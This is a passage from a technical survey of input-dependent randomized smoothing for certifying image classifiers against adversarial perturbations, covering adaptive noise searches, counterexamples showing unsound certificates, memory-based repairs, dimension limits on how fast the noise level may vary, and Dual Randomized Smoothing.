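2. Draw z and compute the network's scores on x + σz. Most of the experiments use a single draw per step.
3. Limit the top two scores to the range from 0.02 to 0.98, then compute R(σ) and its slope.
4. Add 0.0001 times the slope to σ.
5. After K such steps, certify x at the final σ in the standard way, with fresh samples.

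For one example image, the search lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.368, and for another it raised σ from 0.25 to 0.423.

Súkeník and colleagues point out that the limit in step 3 favours large σ, because it reduces a score of 0.9999 to 0.98. In the interval example, where the base classifier outputs A only between −1 and 1, the certified radius at 0 peaks at 0.91, when σ is about 0.3. With the limit, R(σ) keeps rising until σ = 0.43, where A's share falls to 0.98 and the certified radius is about 0.87.

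A more serious problem is that R(σ) usually has no maximum. Under enough noise, one class wins almost everywhere, and the radius then grows with σ without bound. That class may be the wrong one for the image, and the search cannot detect this. In practice, the number of steps, K, limits σ. While both scores are at their limits, each step raises σ by only about 0.0002, so the final σ may depend more on K than on the image.

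### The reported gains and other ways to search

The table shows the certified accuracy that Alfarra and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 for networks trained on images with Gaussian noise. The last column is the average certified radius (ACR).

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 79.9% | 58.3% | 40.1% | 29.2% | 20.2% | 0.591 |
| Chosen per image when certifying | 77.2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 38.3% | 27.6% | 0.784 |
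| Chosen per image in training too | 79.8% | 66.5% | 50.4% | 39.2% | 29.1% | 0.764 |

Choosing σ per image, without retraining, raises certified accuracy from 40.1% to 47.8% at radius 0.5 and from 29.2% to 38.3% at radius 0.75. On ImageNet, the gains at these radii are 4.6 and 3.2 points. The adaptive classifier also certifies a few images at radii of 2 and above, which a fixed σ of 0.5 cannot do with 100,000 samples.

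Each percentage is the best that any of three training noise levels achieved at that radius, so each row combines results from more than one classifier. For the second row, Alfarra and colleagues also selected the number of steps K, so they had more settings to choose from for the adaptive method than for the fixed one.

In *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing Using Quasiconcave Optimization*, Kung and Chen (2024) reran the method on CIFAR-10 and found much smaller gains, from 41% to 44% at radius 0.5 and from 32% to 34% at radius 0.75. The number of steps, K, may explain part of the difference, since Alfarra and colleagues found that certified accuracy rises with K.

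Kung and Chen's own method, QCRS, searches differently, using their finding that for most images the radius rises to a single peak and then falls as σ increases, a property called quasiconcavity. When they checked 20 values of σ per image, about 98% of CIFAR-10 images and over 90% of ImageNet images had such a curve. Few of the curves were concave, a stronger property that would let gradient ascent reliably find the peak.

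If the certified radius has a single peak as σ varies, the sign of the slope is enough to find it. QCRS compares the radius just above and just below the midpoint of a range of σ, then keeps the half that contains the peak. Six rounds narrow the range between 0.12 and 0.5 to a width of about 0.006. Each round takes 1,000 passes through the network, so the search adds about 6% to the computation for an ordinary certificate. At radius 0.5, QCRS reached 54% certified accuracy. Most of its advantage comes from images for which a fixed σ had limited the radius to about 3.8σ.

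Insta-RS (2021), as Súkeník and colleagues describe it, starts from several values of σ and moves each one up or down as long as the estimated radius grows. It uses 500 noisy copies per estimate. ANCER (2021), by a team that overlaps with Alfarra's, gives each pixel value its own noise level and certifies an ellipsoid instead of a ball. It chooses the noise levels to maximize the ellipsoid's volume, so the certified region can extend further in directions where the image tolerates more change.

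Better search doesn't make the resulting radii valid, because σ can still change within the radius.

### A true certificate for the wrong classifier

A one-dimensional example shows how the guarantee fails. Suppose the base classifier outputs B where |x − 2| is below 0.01 and A everywhere else. Let the noise level σ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point where the base classifier's answer changes, following the usual intuition that inputs far from a boundary can tolerate more noise.

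At x = 0 the nearest boundary is at 1.99, so σ(0) = 1.99. Noise of this size has a 0.24% chance of landing in the narrow B region, so the formula gives a radius of 1.99 × Φ⁻¹(0.9976), or about 5.6. At x = 2, the middle of the B region, the nearest boundary is only 0.01 away, so σ(2) = 0.01. About 68% of the noisy copies stay inside the region, so the classifier outputs B.

| Input | σ(x) | Answer with σ(x) | Radius from the formula | Answer with σ = 1.99 |
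|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99 | A | 5.6 | A |
| 2 | 0.01 | B | 0.005 | A |

The input 2 is well within 5.6 of the input 0, yet it gets a different answer. Sampling error doesn't explain this, because the figures in the table assume exact probabilities, and a typical run with 100,000 samples would still certify a radius of about 5.5.

The last column shows the mistake. A classifier that keeps σ = 1.99 everywhere predicts A at both inputs, and the certificate is true of that classifier. But the deployed classifier chooses σ again for every input, so at x = 2 it differs from the certified classifier. Taking more samples or lowering the failure probability α only makes the certificate for the fixed-σ classifier more precise.

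Súkeník and colleagues construct a similar failure for gradient ascent. In their two-dimensional example, the base classifier outputs 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and 0 outside it. At the point (50, 0), R(σ) keeps growing with σ, so with enough steps the search gives a radius well above 50 for the answer 0. The origin is 50 away, so it should also get the answer 0. But a search that starts there from σ = 0.25 lowers σ, and the answer is 1, so the radius is false.

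These examples were built to fail, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the radii reported for real images are false. Many may be true, but a certificate has to rule out every failure within its radius. A sound method must limit how fast σ changes between nearby inputs, or certify the choice of σ as well as the label.

### Repairing the guarantee with a memory

Another repair leaves the search unchanged and gives the classifier a memory of its earlier answers. According to Súkeník and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2021) divide the input space into regions with one σ each and keep every certified ball inside a single region. The 2022 version of *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* acknowledges that the plain method is unsound and adds a similar memory.

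The memory holds every earlier input with its label and certified ball. When a new input arrives, the system computes its σ, label and radius R in the usual way. It then compares the new ball with each stored ball that overlaps it. Let r be the radius of the stored ball and d the distance between the two inputs.

- **The labels agree.** The new input keeps its label and radius.
- **The labels differ and the new input lies inside the stored ball.** The system replaces the new label with the stored one and shrinks the new ball until it fits inside the stored ball. The new radius is the smaller of R and r − d.
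- **The labels differ and the new input lies outside the stored ball.** The new input keeps its label, but its radius shrinks to d − r, so that the balls no longer overlap.

The system then adds the new input to the memory. From then on, any input inside the stored ball gets the stored label, so no later answer can contradict an earlier certificate as long as the system keeps its memory.

In the one-dimensional example, the result depends on which input comes first.

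| Order of arrival | Answer at 0 | Radius at 0 | Answer at 2 | Radius at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 2 | A | 5.6 | A (forced) | 0.005 |
| 2, then 0 | A | 1.995 | B | 0.005 |

If 0 comes first, the ball around it already covers 2, so the system changes the answer at 2 from B to A. If 2 comes first, it keeps the answer B, and the ball around 0 must stop just short of 2.

### Order, restarts and attacks that arrive first

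A classifier with such a memory is no longer a fixed function of its input. Súkeník and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would have to report the lowest certified accuracy over all orders of the test images. They also list several practical consequences:

- A restart erases the earlier certificates. If a camera controls entry to a high-security building, it would have to keep the same memory for its whole working life, since after a restart an attacker could contradict answers from the previous session.
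- The memory grows with every image. A million images of 224 by 224 pixels take about 150 gigabytes without compression, and the system must compare each new image with all of them.
- Separate devices need a shared memory. Without one, a certificate issued by one phone says nothing about the answers of another phone that runs the same network.

An ordinary smoothed classifier has none of these problems, because its certificate holds on every device and at any time.

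Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, also consider the dependence on order a weakness that an attacker might exploit. The simplest way to exploit it is to submit the perturbed input first. Suppose the clean input is 0 and the attacker changes it to 2. The memory is empty, so the classifier answers B and the attack succeeds. If someone later submits 0, the system issues a radius of 1.995, which is consistent with its earlier answer. The system has broken no certificate, even though it failed to protect the clean input from the attack.

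An attacker normally has no reason to submit the original photograph before the altered one, and the system may never receive the original. But in an evaluation, the clean test images come first and fill the memory. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is supposed to be a lower limit on accuracy under any attack of that size, but with a memory, the limit applies only to attacks on images that the system has already certified.

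An attacker can even change the answer for a clean input. Suppose the clean input is 2 and its correct label is B. If the attacker submits 0 first, the system stores a ball of radius 5.6 around 0 with the label A. The input 2 lies inside that ball, so the system labels it A. With a fixed σ, other people's inputs cannot change a clean input's label.

### What the absence of overlaps shows

Alfarra and colleagues reply that the memory never changed a label or a radius in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because they never found two test images with different labels and overlapping balls. They suggest three reasons. Images lie far apart compared with the radii that smoothing can certify. Where balls do overlap, the classifier gives both images the same label, because its training discourages abrupt changes. The radii also stay small because σ has to stay moderate to preserve accuracy.

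This shows that the memory didn't distort the reported figures, but it is very weak evidence that the radii are true. A set of 10,000 test images contains about 50 million pairs, but in nearly all of them the two images are much further apart than the radii. A false certificate usually fails at a point between photographs, where an attacker would look but there is no test image. In the one-dimensional example, the test inputs −5, 0 and 7 all get the answer A, so no two balls with different labels overlap, even though the certificate at 0 is false at 2.

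Súkeník and colleagues show that a classifier could pass the overlap test without being robust. It could classify every image with a small fixed σ and declare a radius of 4 or 5 for all of them. They expect that the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would produce no clashes at these radii either. With the 83% clean accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reported at σ = 0.12, declaring a radius of 4 would give an ACR of about 3.3, more than four times the 0.784 in the table above.

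Alfarra and colleagues consider arbitrary radii and argue that large ones would force many wrong labels, while small ones would certify little. The argument about large radii holds only if inputs fall within the balls around other inputs, which they did not observe on the test images. Until inputs are much denser, then, the memory can't be used to tell a well-founded radius from an invented one. The second of their three reasons also assumes that the classifier gives nearby inputs the same label, which is what the certificate is meant to prove.

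A more informative test would attack each certified image within its claimed radius and choose σ again for every perturbed image, starting with an empty memory. If an attack changed the prediction, the claimed radius would be wrong.

### Checking a claim in a paper or codebase

The error can persist even when researchers discuss it. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) warn that earlier methods have a "soundness pitfall" because the noise at the perturbed input differs from the noise at the clean one. Their method, UCAN, uses a small network to choose a noise level and an average shift for each pixel value. They say it avoids the pitfall and needs no memory because it computes these settings from the clean input and keeps them for every perturbed version.

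Their theorem defines the classifier at x + δ using the noise settings for x, but their prediction procedure generates the noise from the image it receives. When an attacker submits x + δ, the system can't compute the settings for x because it doesn't have x. The theorem therefore applies to a classifier that nobody can run on an attacked image without knowing the original.

The shift makes the gap especially easy to see. Suppose the base classifier outputs A for negative numbers and B for positive ones, the noise has σ = 1, and the settings network adds 10 to every positive input and subtracts 10 from every negative one. At x = 0.01, the noisy copies centre on 10.01 and practically all of them are classified as B, which gives a radius of 3.8, the largest that 100,000 samples can give. But at −0.01, well within that radius, the deployed classifier outputs A. The certificate does not cover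 the settings network, which determines the class here and has not been proven robust.

UCAN's trained network may not behave like this, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the published limit allows shifts large enough to turn any image into almost any other. Hong and colleagues observe that the network produces large shifts to compensate for strong noise. They report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 81% at radius 0.5 and 65% at radius 2.25, where the best earlier method in their comparison has 23%. The 81% and 65% come from the version that adapts to each image, so they are not certified accuracies of the deployed classifier. Two simpler versions of UCAN use the same noise settings for all images and don't have this problem.

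Kung and Chen acknowledge the limitation more directly, writing that deployment may require a consistent σ. They argue that this makes their method less useful but leaves the certificates sound. Each radius is valid for a classifier that uses that image's σ everywhere. But images with different σ have certificates for different classifiers, so the certified accuracy curve over the whole test set does not describe any one of these classifiers.

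Several questions help to find such problems:

- **What does the system compute from the submitted image before it adds noise?** The theorem allows the base classifier to be any function of the noisy copy, so a diffusion model that cleans the copy afterwards is harmless. A noise level, shift or choice of network computed from the image beforehand needs its own proof.
- **Which σ does the theorem use at x + δ?** If it uses σ(x), look for the place where the prediction code obtains σ(x) when it receives only x + δ. If there is no such place, the theorem and the code describe different classifiers.
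- **Do the answers depend on earlier inputs?** Run the test images in reverse order, and again after a restart, with the same random seed for each image. Changed labels or radii reveal a memory, and the claim should then state whose inputs fill it and how long it lasts.
- **Does the code reject a known counterexample?** Replace the network with the function that outputs B only within 0.01 of 2, and use the distance to its boundary as σ(x). Code that certifies the input 0 with a radius above 2 and answers B at 2 is unsound. This test also works without any images or training.
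- **Did the attack include the choice of σ?** An attack that holds σ at its value for the clean image tests the classifier in the certificate, not the deployed one.
- **How many certificates did the code compute for each image?** Choosing σ with separate samples leaves the failure probability unchanged. But if the code certifies the image at 24 values of σ, each with α = 0.001, and reports only the largest radius, the chance of a false bound can reach 2.4%, even before any attacker changes σ.

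## How slowly the noise level must change between nearby inputs

A classifier that sets the noise level for each input does not need a memory if σ(x) changes so slowly that every point within the certified radius gets almost the same noise as x. The certificate then has to account only for the small remaining difference. *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2022) finds that this difference can be at most about 11% for the small images of MNIST and less than 1% for the much larger images of ImageNet.

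### From a flat boundary to a ball

Let x₀ be the input to certify, x₁ a perturbed version of it, and σ₀ and σ₁ the noise levels at x₀ and x₁. The base classifier gives the label A to a share p of the noisy copies of x₀. The proof must cover the worst base classifier with this same share, the one that gives another label, B, to as many noisy copies of x₁ as possible.

To construct this classifier, one gives the label B to the points that are most likely under the noise at x₁ relative to the noise at x₀, until B's share around x₀ reaches 1 − p. For a point z, the logarithm of the relative likelihood is

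‖z − x₀‖² / (2σ₀²) − ‖z − x₁‖² / (2σ₁²) + a constant.

If the noise levels are equal, the squares of z cancel and the expression is linear in z. B's region is then a half-space with a flat boundary, which leads to the standard radius σΦ⁻¹(p). If they differ, a multiple of ‖z‖² remains and the boundary is a sphere:

- If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, B's region is a ball. Its centre lies beyond x₁ on the line from x₀ through x₁, at σ₀² / (σ₀² − σ₁²) times the distance between them.
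- If σ₁ is larger than σ₀, B's region is everything outside a ball whose centre lies on the other side of x₀.

With σ₀ = 0.5 and σ₁ = 0.475, for example, the centre is about ten times as far from x₀ as x₁ is.

The squared distance from a Gaussian point to a fixed centre follows a non-central chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that a noisy copy lands in such a ball. This probability has no simple formula, but standard software computes it. To check a pair of inputs, one finds the ball (or the outside of a ball) that has probability 1 − p under the noise at x₀, then computes the probability of the same region under the noise at x₁. If the second probability is below 1/2, no base classifier consistent with p can change the answer at x₁.

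### Why a small difference in noise matters so much

In high dimension, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have almost the same length. A CIFAR-10 image has N = 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √3072, or 27.7, and almost all lengths fall between 26.6 and 28.8. With σ = 0.45, the typical length is 24.9 and almost all lengths fall between 24.0 and 25.9. The noisy copies of an image made with these two values of σ therefore lie in two thin shells around it that hardly overlap.

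A base classifier could therefore output A when the noisy copy is more than 26.3 from the image and B when it is closer. With σ = 0.5, over 99.99% of copies would get the label A, and with σ = 0.45, over 99.99% would get B. Changing only the noise level reverses the answer. Real networks don't classify by this distance, but a certificate that uses only the share p must also hold for a classifier that does.

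A much smaller difference in σ is enough if p is lower. If p = 0.999 at σ = 0.5, the worst base classifier outputs B whenever the noise is shorter than 26.6, which happens in 0.1% of cases. Reducing σ to 0.48 lowers the typical noise length to 26.6, so about half of the noisy copies get the label B.

The same effect appears in statistics when telling two Gaussians apart. Total variation distance measures how little two distributions overlap, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018) proves upper and lower bounds on this distance that differ only by a constant factor. *On Differentially Private Sampling from Gaussian and Product Distributions* (2023) gives a form in which the distance grows in proportion to a measure of how much the covariances differ, as long as the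 distributions still overlap substantially. For an image with N values that all get the same amount of noise, that measure is √N · |σ₁²/σ₀² − 1|. The same relative change in σ therefore makes the measure about 16 times as large for an ImageNet image with 196,608 values as for an MNIST image with 784. Each value acts like one more observation of the noise level, so a small difference is easier to detect in a larger image.

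### The smallest allowed ratio

Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a simple limit. If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the certificate at x₀ cannot cover x₁ unless

σ₁/σ₀ ≥ √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p) / N)).

For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.999:

1. −ln(0.001) is 6.908, and dividing by 3,072 gives 0.00225.
2. The square root of 0.00225 is 0.0474, and twice that is 0.0948.
3. The square root of 1 − 0.0948 is 0.951.

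The noise level at x₁ must therefore be at least 95.1% of the noise level at x₀, however close together the two inputs are. A slightly sharper version of the limit gives these thresholds, where p = 0.99993 is the highest value that 100,000 samples can establish at α = 0.001:

| Share p | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
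| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| 0.99993 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.993 |

A similar limit applies to increases. On CIFAR-10 with p = 0.999, σ₁ can be at most about 4.8% larger than σ₀.

These thresholds are necessary but not sufficient, because they apply even at distance zero. As x₁ moves away from x₀, the shift of the noise also reduces the same safety margin. With σ₀ = 0.5 and p = 0.999, a constant noise level gives a radius of 1.55. To certify a radius of just 1 with varying noise, σ₁ at that distance must be at least about 0.485, or 97% of σ₀.

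The search used by Alfarra and colleagues can produce noise levels that differ by much more than this limit. It lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image, a ratio of 0.74. If a nearby image kept σ = 0.5, no certificate of this kind could cover both. Insta-RS tries a grid of values, and Súkeník and colleagues point out that one step on such a grid can change σ by 3%, which is already too much for ImageNet. If a rule for σ(x) relies on random samples, two runs on the same image may also return values that differ by more than the limit.

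Estimating the runner-up label's share separately, instead of using 1 − p, doesn't avoid the limit. Neither does using an older proof based on the Rényi divergence, another measure of how different two distributions are. The divergence between the noise distributions also grows with N, even when x₀ and x₁ coincide.

The same pictures lie further apart at higher resolution, with distances growing in proportion to √N, but this does not give σ more room to change. The distances to the decision boundary grow at the same rate, so σ must as well in order to certify them. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that the permitted rate of change in σ then falls as 1/N, faster than distances grow. The relative difference in σ between two random test images must therefore shrink towards zero as 1/√N.

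### A certificate for slowly varying noise

A function σ(x) is semi-elastic with rate r if

|ln σ(x₀) − ln σ(x₁)| ≤ r · ‖x₀ − x₁‖

for every pair of inputs. In other words, moving a distance R can change σ by a factor of at most e^(rR). With r = 0.01, σ can change by about 1% over a distance of 1, and it takes a distance of 69 to double. No two CIFAR-10 images are that far apart, since the greatest possible distance between them is 55.

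This condition makes certification practical. Checking every point near x₀ would be impossible, but Súkeník and colleagues prove that at each distance only the two most extreme noise levels matter. If the certificate covers both, it also covers everything in between. The procedure for one input is:

1. Compute σ₀ = σ(x₀) and estimate p from noisy copies in the usual way.
2. For a trial radius R, compute the lowest and highest noise levels that r allows at that distance, σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR).
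3. For each of them, compute B's worst-case share from the chi-squared distribution.
4. Increase R until one of the two shares reaches 1/2. The certified radius is the largest R at which both are still below it.

Because σ(x) is a fixed function, the guarantee does not depend on earlier inputs. On CIFAR-10, certification takes 15 to 20 seconds per image, compared with 15 for constant noise. But when σ₁ is very close to σ₀, the inputs to the chi-squared functions become so large that the software loses precision. Súkeník and colleagues avoid this by assuming a slightly larger difference between σ₀ and σ₁ than r allows, which is safe but gives a smaller radius. Even so, the calculation is too unstable for images as large as ImageNet's.

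This certificate can never exceed σ₀Φ⁻¹(p), the ordinary radius for a classifier that uses σ₀ everywhere. The base classifier could have a flat boundary at exactly that distance from x₀. If x₁ is past the boundary, more than half of its noisy copies are too, whatever σ₁ is. The answer at x₁ is then B, so no valid certificate can include x₁. Varying the noise therefore helps an input only if it gives that input a better σ₀ than the shared one and the benefit outweighs the loss from the variation.

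The loss depends on both r and σ₀. The table applies the certificate to CIFAR-10 images with p = 0.999:

| σ₀ | Constant noise | r = 0.01 | r = 0.02 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 1.55 | 1.44 | 1.21 | 0.38 |

With r = 0.1, σ could double over a distance of 7, enough for real adaptation. But an image with σ₀ = 0.5 would have a radius of only 0.38, about the same as with a constant σ of 0.12. With r = 0.01, the radius shrinks only slightly, but σ hardly varies.

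A formula that Súkeník and colleagues do not give, but which reproduces these values closely, shows how the quantities interact:

R ≈ σ₀Φ⁻¹(p) / √(1 + 2N r²σ₀²).

The loss is negligible when r · σ₀ · √(2N) is well below 1. Larger noise levels therefore need a smaller r, partly because they yield larger certified radii, over which σ can change more.

### Noise set by the nearest training images

The certificate works for any semi-elastic function, so the remaining task is to find one that gives more noise to robust inputs. Súkeník and colleagues use the distance to the training images:

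σ(x) = σ_b · exp(r · (D(x) − m)),

where D(x) is the average distance from x to its k = 20 nearest training images, σ_b is a base noise level and m is a constant. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any fixed image by at most that much, so D(x) cannot change faster either, and the function is semi-elastic with rate r.

The idea is that an image far from all others is probably also far from the decision boundary, while boundaries are more likely to run near dense clusters, which strongly influence training. This is a rough guess, because D(x) ignores labels and an isolated image can still lie close to a boundary.

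On CIFAR-10, m is set to 5 so that the images with the closest neighbours receive noise of about σ_b. With r = 0.01, the average image receives only 5% more. The experiments compare varying noise with constant noise at σ = 0.12, 0.25 and 0.50, using σ_b = σ and r = 0.01 or 0.02. Varying the noise improved certified accuracy at 0.12 and 0.25 but generally reduced it at 0.50, as the loss at large σ₀ would suggest. The improvement was clearest near the ceiling of about 3.8σ, the radius at which certified accuracy with constant noise drops abruptly to zero. Varying the noise raises this ceiling for some images.

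Súkeník and colleagues also trained eight networks per setting to compare clean accuracy and the differences between classes. The first row of the table shows constant noise at σ_b, the second shows varying noise with r = 0.01, and the third shows constant noise at the average of the varying levels (0.126, 0.263 or 0.53). The class spread is the standard deviation of the ten class accuracies, in percentage points.

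| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, σ_b = 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Class spread, σ_b = 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at σ_b | 85.1% | 79.2% | 67.4% | 7.6 | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| Varying | 85.2% | 78.0% | 67.3% | 7.6 | 9.9 | 12.0 |
| Constant at the average | 85.3% | 78.0% | 67.3% | 7.6 | 10.1 | 12.3 |

None of the differences in clean accuracy between the first two rows is statistically significant. The largest, 1.2 points at σ_b = 0.25, also appears when the noise is held constant at the higher average, so varying the noise probably did not cause it. On MNIST, the differences are at most 0.05 points. Class disparities hardly change either, although reducing them was one reason for varying the noise.

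The third row also explains the gains in certified accuracy. Súkeník and colleagues found that varying the noise did not beat constant noise with the same average, even at σ_b = 0.12, where it had done best against the lower constant. The gains at 0.12 and 0.25 therefore seem to come from using about 5% more noise overall, which requires no new certificate. This comparison of certified accuracy used only one trained network per setting, so it could have missed a small advantage from varying the noise.

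They also used the varying noise in training, where it needs no proof. On CIFAR-10, this reduced class disparities compared with training at constant σ_b, most clearly at σ_b = 0.50, where the spread fell from 13.5 to 12.1 points. But training with constant noise at the varying noise's higher average level reduced it to 12.0.

A poor choice of σ(x) could explain these results as well as the dimension limit could. To separate the two, Súkeník and colleagues created artificial data that suit their function, with one class in a narrow cone and the points densest near its tip. They then increased the number of dimensions, lowering r as they did so:

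| Dimensions | r | Clean accuracy, constant noise | Clean accuracy, varying noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| 18 | 0.05 | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| 60 | 0.03 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| 180 | 0.01 | 71.3% | 72.6% |
| 400 | 0.005 | 62.3% | 62.3% |

Varying the noise also produced larger certified radii on these data. The test sets are small, so a difference of one or two points could partly be chance, but the gain in accuracy disappears at 400 dimensions, about half as many as an MNIST image has. Even a well-matched σ(x) may therefore help little on images. Súkeník and colleagues are more hopeful and think σ(x) could improve if it measured distance by what images show, since two pictures of the same thing can be far apart pixel by pixel.

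Anderson and colleagues see no notable improvement in certified accuracy from the method over constant noise. Sun and colleagues call its adaptivity "severely limited" and instead keep σ exactly constant within each certified ball, so the dimension limit doesn't apply.

### Learning the noise level with a network of limited slope

The nearest-neighbour rule has a fixed form and requires the training images at test time. Bergstrom, Sager and Anderson, in *Certifiably Robust Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing via Lipschitz Standard Deviation Networks*, replace it with a small neural network that learns σ(x). A function is Lipschitz with constant s if its output never changes by more than s times the distance the input moves, so s limits its slope. Limiting the slope of σ(x) has much the same purpose as semi-elasticity, which limits the slope of ln σ(x).

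Their theorem uses the base classifier's average scores on noisy copies instead of its votes, and it has three conditions. The noise level never falls below a minimum σ_min, its slope is at most s, and every average score lies between p_min and 1 − p_min. All three are easy to enforce. The noise network's last layer adds σ_min to a number that cannot be negative, training rescales the network's weights at every step to limit the slope, and the base classifier mixes a tiny constant into its scores. The certified radius is then

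R = (Φ⁻¹(highest average score) − Φ⁻¹(second highest)) / (2L), where

L = (1 + 2sK) / σ_min and K = ε₀ · f(ε₀) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_min)).

Here d is the number of input values, f is the density of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, ε₀ is the value that this distribution exceeds with probability p_min, and φ is the standard normal density. If s = 0, L is 1/σ and the formula gives the standard radius. The proof also requires K to be largest at p_min. Bergstrom and colleagues prove this only for scores near 1/2, but their plots for d = 784 indicate that it holds down to a p_min of 10⁻¹⁰.

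Bergstrom and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with a two-layer base classifier, trained against attacks, and a two-layer noise network. They set σ_min = 0.65, s = 0.5 and p_min = 10⁻⁷, used 1,000 noisy copies per image, and compared the method with constant noise at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At small radii, the learned noise level matched the high certified accuracy of the two lower constants, and at large radii it matched the robustness of σ = 1. Certification took 9.3 milliseconds per image, nearly the same as with constant noise.

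They do not report the value of L. The following calculation is not theirs, but it needs only their formula and settings:

1. A chi-squared variable with 784 degrees of freedom exceeds 1,007.5 with probability 10⁻⁷, so ε₀ ≈ 1,007.5.
2. At that value, ε₀ · f(ε₀) is about 1.160 × 10⁻⁵. Since Φ⁻¹(10⁻⁷) is −5.199, the normal density there is about 5.380 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing gives K ≈ 21.56.
3. L = (1 + 2 × 0.5 × 21.56) / 0.65 ≈ 34.7.
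4. The scores lie between 10⁻⁷ and 1 − 10⁻⁷, so the difference in the radius formula is at most 2 × 5.199. The largest possible radius is therefore 5.199 / 34.7 ≈ 0.15.

But the plotted curves extend to radii of about 3, twenty times as far. The theorem can certify a radius of 3 only if L is at most 5.199 / 3 ≈ 1.73. This requires 1 + 43.1s to be at most 1.73 × 0.65 ≈ 1.13, so the slope s must be at most about 0.003.

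Two MNIST images are at most 28 apart, so with this slope σ would differ by less than 0.09 between any two of them. If the theorem certifies the plotted radii, the learned noise level must therefore be nearly constant. Training may well have produced such a network, since it penalizes large weights and maximizes the average certified radius, which grows as the slope falls. But 0.5 is only an upper limit on the slope, and Bergstrom and colleagues do not report the slope after training. If it was much above 0.003, the theorem does not certify the largest radii in the plot.

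The theory of Súkeník and colleagues confirms that a slope of 0.5 is too steep. For an image with 784 values, raising σ from 0.65 to about 0.74 is enough for the worst base classifier to change its answer, even if A's share was 1 − 10⁻⁷. A slope of 0.5 allows this rise within a distance of about 0.17. A sharper proof could therefore improve on 0.15 only slightly.

Choosing a different p_min would not help much either, because K depends mainly on the dimension. Even at a score of 1/2, K is 19.8 on MNIST, close to √(d/2). The same approximation gives about 39 for CIFAR-10 and 314 for an ImageNet image with 196,608 values. A slope of 1/(2K) doubles L and so halves every radius. That slope is about 0.025 on MNIST, 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0016 on ImageNet.

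The formula also gives little reason to vary the noise. It contains σ_min but not σ(x), so adding more than the minimum noise to an image helps only if it makes the classifier's average scores more decisive, and noise usually makes them less decisive.

The plot also shows radii larger than the usual confidence bound allows. With 1,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, that bound limits the radius to about 2.46σ, or 1.6 at σ = 0.65. Bergstrom and colleagues mention no confidence bound, so they probably computed these radii directly from the average scores. If so, the radii are estimates with no stated failure probability.

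The most useful missing comparison is with a constant σ of 0.65. This value lies between two of the constants already tested, and the formula would allow radii of up to 3.4 with it. A network using it might also stay accurate on clean images, since the MNIST networks of Súkeník and colleagues still reached 98.9% at σ = 0.5. A well-chosen constant could therefore explain the whole result.

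## Certifying the choice of noise level or model as well as the label

When σ(x) changes gradually, the noise differs slightly at almost every point of the certified ball, which weakens the certificate. A system can avoid this by choosing σ from a short list and proving that it makes the same choice everywhere in the ball. Outside the ball, σ can jump from 0.25 to 1.0. The same reasoning applies to systems that choose between whole networks. In both cases, the selector, the model that makes the choice, needs its own certificate.

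### Why a constant choice is enough

Let s(x) be the selector's choice at x, and let g(x, s) be the label that x receives under the choice s. Suppose two things hold around an input x₀:

- The selector makes the choice s(x₀) at every point closer to x₀ than R_s.
- If the choice stays fixed at s(x₀), the label does not change at any point closer to x₀ than R_c.

For any x closer to x₀ than both radii,

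g(x, s(x)) = g(x, s(x₀)) = g(x₀, s(x₀)).

The first equality holds because the choice at x is the same as at x₀, and the second holds because the label is stable under that choice. The deployed system therefore gives the same label as at x₀ within a radius equal to the smaller of R_s and R_c.

The dimension limit of Súkeník and colleagues does not apply here, because it comes from changes in σ inside the certified ball, where σ is now constant. The usual radius formula, σΦ⁻¹(p), therefore holds for images of any size. Two neighbouring regions can use noise levels that differ by a factor of four, but no certified ball can cross the border between them.

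The short list matters because a network that outputs σ as a continuous number will rarely give exactly the same number throughout a ball. Choosing from a list is a classification task, so any method that certifies labels can also certify the choice.

### Dual Randomized Smoothing

Dual Randomized Smoothing, which Sun and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses randomized smoothing for both certificates. On CIFAR-10, the list of noise levels is 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The selector is an ordinary image network with one output for each of these, and its own noise level, σ_e, is the same for every image. To certify an image x:

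1. Run the standard smoothing procedure on the selector, with noise σ_e and failure probability α/2. This gives a noise level σ_c, a lower bound p_s on its share of the votes, and the selector's radius R_s = σ_eΦ⁻¹(p_s).
2. Run the same procedure on the base classifier, with noise σ_c and failure probability α/2. This gives a label, a lower bound p_c on its share, and the label's radius R_c = σ_cΦ⁻¹(p_c).
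3. Report the label with the smaller of the two radii. If either lower bound is 1/2 or less, there is no certificate.

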